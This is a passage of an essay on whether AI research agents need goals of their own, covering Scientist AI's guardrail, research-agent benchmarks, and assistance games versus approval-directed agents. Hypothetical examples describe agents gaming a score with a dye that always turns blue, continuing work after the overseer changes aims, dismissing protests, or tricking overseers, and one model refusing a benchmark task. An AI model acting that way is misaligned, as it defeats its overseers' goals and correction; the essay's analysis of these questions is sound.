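Philosophers argued about this division of labour long before anyone proposed building it into a machine. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. The strength required depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Likewise, the small company should adopt the dye if its chance of lasting is above 44 per cent, but the large one should do so only if the chance is above 90.9 per cent. As Douglas recounts in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Rudner was one of several philosophers of the period who found values even in the part of science that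 others had reserved for reason and evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can assign them probabilities instead. A physician deciding whether to vaccinate a child and a veterinarian deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey may need different degrees of certainty that a vaccine is safe. A single verdict of "accepted" can't serve them both, but each can use the same probability and weigh it against how bad a mistake would be. Scientist AI is close to an automated version of Jeffrey's scientist, since it estimates probabilities and leaves the decisions to others.

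Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on a probability of 60 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 60 per cent. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she strengthens it and defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

A supporter of Jeffrey can answer that being 60 per cent confident of rain is just a state of mind and does not involve accepting a further claim about one's confidence. That seems logically right. But in practice, a scientist who reports a probability has to stop working on it at some point, and another week's work might have changed the number. Whether the extra week is worthwhile depends on how bad an error would be.

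For the dye, we can calculate the cost. If a company would lose L when the dye fails, adopting is worth

10p − L(1 − p) = (10 + L)p − L

An error of one percentage point in p therefore changes the estimated value of adopting by 0.18 for the small company and 1.10 for the large one. These amounts are also the most each company could lose by acting on the wrong estimate. The large company needs an estimate about six times as accurate to limit its possible loss to the same amount. So Rudner was right that the seriousness of a mistake affects how carefully a scientist should work out a probability. But each company can state how large an error it will tolerate, and the system can keep computing until its estimated error is below that limit. Bengio and colleagues propose confidence intervals for errors that come from limited computing. Users could check these intervals against cases where the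 right answer later became known.

Scientist AI also has to treat some claims as true before it calculates any probabilities. Its training data records most claims as things people said, but direct measurements and proofs as facts. If a technician notes that a test strip turned blue, the sign of a good result, the designers have to decide whether to record that the strip turned blue or only that the technician said so.

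Jeffrey later devised a rule for learning from evidence that is itself uncertain. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the strip really turned blue, the probability that the dye will last is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The designers then don't have to treat the blue strip as a fact, but somebody or something has to supply the 80 per cent.

LawZero's guardrail fits Rudner's description more directly, because it must use a probability to decide whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. If the limit were a doubling of the odds, for example, the guardrail would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 to 2.5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues leave people to choose both the harm and the limit, and they regard these choices as value judgments that the theorem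 cannot settle.

### Which hypotheses to consider, and when to stop

The system can only average over hypotheses that have been proposed. In the 2026 design, a separate component called the Explainer, or generator, proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The predictor estimates how likely they are to be true, and the final answer averages over several sets of them. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the generator does not have to be neutral, because the predictor checks its output. Similarly, mathematicians don't need to trust whoever wrote a proof if they can check every line.

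Checking is better at catching false statements than omissions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that laboratory contamination makes the heat test come out good regardless of the dye. A good result then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.91 if the dye will last and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19 if it won't. After a good result, the dye's chance of lasting is 0.91/(0.91 + 0.19), or 83 per cent, instead of 90. A company that would lose 60 if the dye failed needs at least 86 per cent, so it will reject the dye if somebody thinks of contamination and adopt it if nobody does. A generator could cause this mistake just by leaving out contamination, even if everything it proposed were true.

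Bengio and colleagues accept that no practical search can guarantee that the system will consider every good theory. They compare the search to a visually impaired person trying to find all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed. The safety case also requires the Explainer to consider whether each claim that someone has asserted is true. If a technician had once written that the samples looked contaminated, the Explainer would have to consider contamination. These rules help with ideas that somebody has already had, but much of research taste is recognising the promise of ideas that nobody has written down.

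A generator might learn to find such ideas without caring what happens in clinics. Training could reward it for statements that made the predictor's answers more accurate, whether the news about the dye was good or bad. By Butlin's criterion, it might still count as pursuing accurate answers, though not a dye that lasts, because it would produce each statement for the sake of the answer that the statement makes possible.

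Designers can make many of the remaining choices. They pick the language the system uses to measure a theory's length, the questions it practises on and how long it may take. The safety case requires that questions about safety make up a minimum share of the training. Giving a question more weight does not mean giving more weight to one of its answers. For example, a system can study malaria twice as carefully as coins without favouring the conclusion that a malaria test works.

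Neglecting a question can still have the effect of a bias. If the system spends little time on the dye, its estimate may stay at 85 per cent when more work would have raised it to 95. The large company would then reject a dye it should have adopted, even though nothing in the system was biased against the dye.

Users can give the system their payoffs, their tolerance for error and any hypotheses they want it to consider. A computation can have a value just as an experiment can, so users can also tell the system to stop when more computing is unlikely to improve their decision by more than it costs. Estimating that value takes computing too, so at some level there has to be a fixed limit, such as an hour or a sum of money. People can set that limit, but they have to do it before they know what a longer search would have found.

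This is easiest when users know what they want. A mathematician who hopes to understand prime numbers better cannot assign 10 points to a theorem she has not yet imagined. She could instead tell the system, as it works, which of two questions she would rather have answered, and it could learn her payoffs from her choices, as a reward model learns from its raters. But she could choose only among the questions the generator produced.

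## Research agents that choose experiments for a set goal

A mathematician may be unable to say in advance what she wants from a theorem, but many engineering problems have a score that measures success. Once someone sets that score as the goal, an AI research agent can work towards it for days, designing each experiment, reading the result and deciding what to try next.

### Forty hours on one processor

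Jaffe and Sherburn's test, TasteVal, has eight tasks from AI research, such as choosing text to train a language model on and making a model resist hostile prompts. The tasks are secret so that models cannot train on them, but the paper describes a similar task that is not in the test. In that task, the agent has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select 500 million to train a small language model. The score is the trained model's average error in predicting new text across the nine languages.

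Each language counts equally, although the collection has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. An agent that gave every language an equal share of the training text would have to use the Zulu text more than four times. The agent has to treat the languages as equally important, but it doesn't need an opinion on how much Zulu should matter.

The model under test, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words, and a second model, the Coder, writes the code for it. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt can use one GPU for 40 hours. The Researcher sees its scores on one dataset, but its final score comes from a hidden one.

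Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, with at least two on each task. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt, which is harder to beat than a typical expert's attempt.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker one:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach it

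The weaker attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. So if the model never catches up and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

The overall result is a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A model that is four times as fast as the expert on one task and a quarter as fast on another gets √(4 × 0.25) = 1. An ordinary average would give 2.1 and make the model look about twice as good as the expert. Because this method doesn't count performance beyond the expert's best score, Jaffe and Sherburn compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result.

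Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differed greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

Part of this skill is prediction, since a researcher who knows how an experiment will turn out can skip it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier attempts to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from assuming each score would equal the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows.

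The test also gives some evidence about whether a judge has to carry out its own decisions. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it both designed and programmed the experiments, and 0.84 when it only designed them. The difference is well within the margin of error, so having another system do the programming had no detectable effect on the multiplier.

A separate predictor can also help an agent decide what to run. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used existing language models, without further training, to predict which of an agent's candidate solutions was most promising. The agent's average score on a set of machine-learning tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the predictor could run small pilot experiments. These models need preferences only in the weakest sense, despite their name.

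### When the score is hidden

TasteVal does not test how well an agent chooses what to work on, and the agent normally knows how its work will be scored. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the Researcher that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so they might have done worse too.

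Both models made their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those results often predicted the hidden score poorly. The models were in much the same position as an adviser to a foundation that has not spelled out its aim. They needed an accurate belief about someone else's standard, which they could not have gained just by wanting a high score more.

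Some of the models' weaknesses look like a lack of concern for the truth. The strongest experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and they later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. An expert may measure the variation first because she dreads fooling herself, but a one-line instruction could get a model to do the same.

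The experts' interest in their fields did not lead them to inventions here. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model check 540 of the solutions that models submitted, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either. Of these, 72 per cent combined known components and 20 per cent followed a known recipe with adjusted settings. Forty hours on a problem with a clear score may be a poor setting for finding out what curiosity contributes.

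### Next steps in real projects

Real projects seldom have a clear score. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test based on sessions in which the company's researchers worked with Claude on open questions, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 per cent of the time, and preferred the step from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

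Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers did badly, so these figures do not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. To check that the judge was not simply favouring the models, Anthropic included a control set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. On these, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The advice would be hard to use, because always following it would help a researcher when her own next step was weak but hurt her when it was strong, and she would not know at the time which it was.

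People set the questions in all these sessions, and also in a project where Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve with correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted to know.

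Kanke's rTaste gives agents more freedom by letting them propose the experiments. Six models received seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments based on each paper, five at a time. The agent named a passing result for each experiment, estimated the probability of getting it, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. A fresh copy of the same model, shown only the paper and the five descriptions, then made its own forecasts and ranking.

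If an agent gained insight from designing an experiment, or paid closer attention because the idea was its own, it should have forecast the result better than the fresh copy. Kanke measured accuracy with the Brier score:

(probability forecast − outcome)²

Each forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the experiment passes and 0.49 if it fails. The agents averaged 0.192, only 0.006 better than the fresh copies, which is within the margin of error. Both did better than forecasts based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed, which scored 0.240. However, the descriptions of the experiments had to be detailed enough for another program to run them, so they may have given the fresh copies most of what the agents knew.

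The agents' rankings were not much better. They ranked first the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick, but taking the experiment that the agent wrote first would have done about as well. The experiments they ranked first passed 47 per cent of the time, and those they ranked last passed 29 per cent of the time. This difference could reflect a wish to succeed, although experiments that pass also tend to give clearer evidence.

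The agents also knew that their rankings would not decide which experiments went ahead. They might have reasoned more carefully if the rankings had determined how a budget was spent. An experiment could test this, but it would have to separate the effect of having a stake in the result from the effect of an instruction that made careful ranking part of the job.

### Why inquiry might need wanting

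Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks a system without a goal cannot evaluate anything. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse," he told Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. He does not count predicting the next word as a goal, because an accurate prediction does not change the world.

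Sutton made a related argument in a speech about discovery, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*. He argued that a discoverer must produce variations, evaluate them and keep the ones that work. Ordinary generative AI can produce variations, he said, but a good new idea is lost if nothing recognises its value.

Sutton is right that nothing is better or worse without a standard, but a system can apply a standard it did not choose, as several of his own examples do. He credits AlphaGo with true creativity, and its standard was winning at Go. For AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs, the standard is formal validity. He also accepts that people can do the evaluating, such as by picking the best of several images. In the interview with Patel, he said that mathematical systems are in some way given the goal of finding a proof.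 So his argument supports the claim that a system needs a goal, but not that the goal must come from the system itself.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a human brain might work, focuses on how a thinker finds ideas. In his account of the brain, one part produces thoughts and another judges how promising they are. A person compares approaches as they come to mind and pursues whichever seems better. Choosing what to think about is therefore a kind of action that people learn by trial and error. On a new problem there is no successful train of thought to copy, so something has to make one line of thought more attractive than another. Byrnes expects designers to build in curiosity because it makes an AI more capable. He also thinks it would make the AI more dangerous, since the AI might satisfy its curiosity at people's expense.

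The essayist Gwern Branwen makes a similar case about computation in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He is replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that powerful AI could remain a tool like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky thought it a category error to say that such a program wants anything. Gwern argues that even answering a question well involves many choices, including which parts of the input the system examines closely, how long it computes, which examples it learns from and what new data it requests.

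Gwern concludes that systems that learn to choose which data to collect will give better answers than systems that cannot. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they arrive can often stop it long before a trial with a fixed number of patients would end. AlphaGo first learned by predicting human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that were not in the human records.

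Long projects add another reason, because plans fail. The essay *“Intelligence” → “Relentless, Creative Resourcefulness”* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, the argument that a system without such resourcefulness would eventually get stuck and give up. But the essay points out that language models do difficult intellectual work without relying much on it.

These arguments make it plausible that an inquirer needs something to guide its choice of what to do next. They don't settle whether it needs something like the passion for discovery that Polanyi described, or only a way to estimate which step will help most.

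### The value of the next thought

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a formula for such estimates in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action, which is worthwhile if it is likely to improve what the system does next by more than it costs:

value of a computation = expected value of the best choice after it − value of the best choice now − cost of the delay

This applies the value of information to a system's own thinking, an approach known as rational metareasoning.

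Suppose an agent is trying to make the malaria test's dye last longer. It expects experiment A to add 5 days to the dye's shelf life and experiment B to add 4. Before choosing, it could take ten minutes to simulate B. The simulation would have a 25 per cent chance of raising its estimate for B to 7 days and a 75 per cent chance of lowering it to 3.

Without the simulation, the agent should run A and expect 5 days. With it, the agent would run B if the estimate rose and A if it fell, so it could expect 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 5 = 5.5 days. The simulation therefore adds an expected half a day, before accounting for the delay. If the laboratory normally gains 1.2 days of shelf life per hour of work, it loses 0.2 days by waiting ten minutes, and the agent should run the simulation. If it normally gains 6 days per hour, it loses a full day by waiting, and the agent should start experiment A at once.

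Simulating A instead would be a waste of time if it could only change A's estimate to 4.5 or 5.5 days, since A would still look better than B. If the agent has already simulated B and lowered B's estimate to 3 days, and more work could raise it only to 4, it should stop thinking about B too. Unlike a person who stops out of boredom, the agent can stop because more thinking wouldn't change its choice.

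To make these estimates quickly, Russell and Wefald considered one computation at a time, as if the system would act immediately afterwards. This shortcut can miss computations that are useful only in combination, just as one heat test was worthless to the large company but two were valuable.

In TasteVal, the Researcher's thinking does not count towards the 40 hours, so thinking during an experiment barely affects the score. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to make Opus 5.0 think more by requiring it to write at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle, unless the current experiment finished first. This version searched the literature more widely, often made numerical predictions before seeing results, and listed conditions for abandoning an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, though the 95 per cent interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement. A crude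 rule about when the model could stop thus led it to do things that an eager scientist might do without prompting.

The metareasoning formula does not fully answer Byrnes, because it can only rank thoughts the agent has already considered having. It also needs figures such as the 25 per cent chance, which an agent would have to learn from experience. Curiosity may be a useful shortcut, just as hunger spares an animal from calculating its energy needs. *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) proposes translating curiosity, interest and surprise into objectives a machine can compute. A machine with such an objective would have a desire-like state directed at learning, but it could still be indifferent to whether the dye lasts.

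### Whether a borrowed goal is enough

One could reply to Sutton, Byrnes and Gwern that an agent can do all of this for a goal someone else set. The TasteVal results support that reply for problems with a clear score. But the agent still has to pursue the goal. If the Researcher measures random variation now so that it can interpret later experiments, it takes one step for the sake of another, and by Butlin's criterion it has a goal. Anyone who replies this way therefore accepts that something desire-like is at work, at least in the system made up of the Researcher, its instructions and the surrounding program, and denies only that the agent must care about anything beyond the task.

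An agent might make less effort towards a borrowed goal, as bored employees often do. Among older models, OpenAI's o1 often struggled to improve much on its first solution and mostly adjusted that solution's settings. Jaffe and Sherburn found that only 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts improved after the first 30 hours, compared with 43 per cent of Fable 5.1's. Both models had borrowed goals, so that alone does not explain the difference. Fable 5.1 may have had more ideas left to try, or its training may have given it a stronger tendency to finish what users ask for. Even that tendency would be directed at the assigned task, not at better language models for their own sake.

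A narrow goal can also make an agent ignore discoveries, but an assigned goal can be broad. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould had killed the bacteria around it in one of his dishes, which led to penicillin. An agent scored only on how well it grew bacteria would have thrown the dish away. But an agent told to look for anything that might help patients would have had a reason to keep it, even if it hadn't chosen that aim and felt no sympathy for patients.

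Broad goals are harder to train for, and it is less clear how well current agents pursue them. In *Superhuman Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 conference talk, Raileanu says that current systems are excellent at step-by-step improvements but struggle to come up with their own research problems. When agents in Kanke's study were free to choose, 66 per cent of their experiments built on the paper they had read, 24 per cent checked one of its claims, and only 5 per cent opened a direction that the paper had merely suggested. The agents may have lacked curiosity, not known what else was worth trying, or learned in training to stay close to the material they were given.

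### Wanting a result, pursuing a score and serving a person

Suppose a foundation wants a dye that will keep malaria tests working for six months, and it scores each dye by how blue a test strip turns after a month in a hot chamber. One dye turns bright blue whether or not the blood is infected. An agent that pursues the score would choose this dye, while an agent that wants working malaria tests for their own sake would reject it. But if the foundation later decides to fund vaccines instead, the second agent still has a reason to keep working on the dye. The first agent may have one too, because it can't raise its score if it stops.

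A third kind of agent has one general aim, which is to serve whatever the foundation values. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described this mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff:

payoff to both = U(outcome, θ)

Here θ stands for what the person values. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability distribution over θ and has to learn more from what the person does.

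In a hypothetical case, experiment A could make the malaria test cheaper and experiment B could make it more reliable. The machine estimates a 60 per cent chance that the foundation cares most about price and a 40 per cent chance that it cares most about reliability.

| Choice | Payoff if price matters most | Payoff if reliability matters most | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
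| Run B | 4 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Ask, then run the better one | 10 | 8 | 9.2 |

Asking improves the expected payoff by 3.2, so the machine should ask unless the delay would lower it by more than that. If the foundation says that reliability matters most, the machine switches to B. The answer changes its belief about the foundation but not its aim. An order to stop work would also be evidence about what the foundation values.

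The weakness of this arrangement is that the machine may become confident in a false belief. If it were 99 per cent sure that price mattered most, asking would improve the expected payoff by only 0.08, and even a short delay could seem to outweigh that gain. If it had ruled out the truth altogether, it would attribute every protest to something else.

Paul Christiano, who led the backflip experiment, proposed a different kind of agent in 2014. An approval-directed agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action after long thought, then takes the action with the highest estimate. It does not search for the action that leads to the best outcome. So if the foundation would rather answer a question than have the agent guess, the agent asks, even when it is 99 per cent sure of the answer. Tricking the overseer into a higher rating would not help if she would disapprove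 of the trick on reflection. But the agent's choices are only as good as the overseer's considered judgment, so an overseer who cannot recognise a promising experiment will get poor ones. Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help the overseer think.

Either of these aims has to have the right target. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, discusses a system that wants whatever its own reward mechanism is set up to reward, and suggests that the closest human equivalent may be hedonism. That aim would also be general, but it would serve the mechanism. If the mechanism rewarded bright blue strips, the system would want them, regardless of what the foundation had hoped to learn from them.

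All these agents can have preferences in the thinnest sense, because each can choose consistently as long as its beliefs stay the same. None of them needs to feel any liking. They differ in the second sense of preference, the internal state that steers their choices. The first agent's state is directed at the score, and the second's at working malaria tests. In the assistance game, the machine's state is directed at satisfying the foundation's values, and its view of what those values are is a belief. The approval-directed agent is less clear. Its estimate of the overseer's rating is also a belief, and its only desire-like part may be its disposition to take the action with the highest estimate.

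One could tell some of these agents apart if the foundation changed its mind halfway through the project. Suppose it announces that it now needs tests for cold mountain clinics, but nobody updates the score. An agent that pursues the score will go on heating strips. An agent that wants malaria tests to work might switch, depending on where it thinks the tests would do the most good. The assistance machine and the approval-directed agent should both start testing strips in the cold, or at least ask whether the old score still applies.
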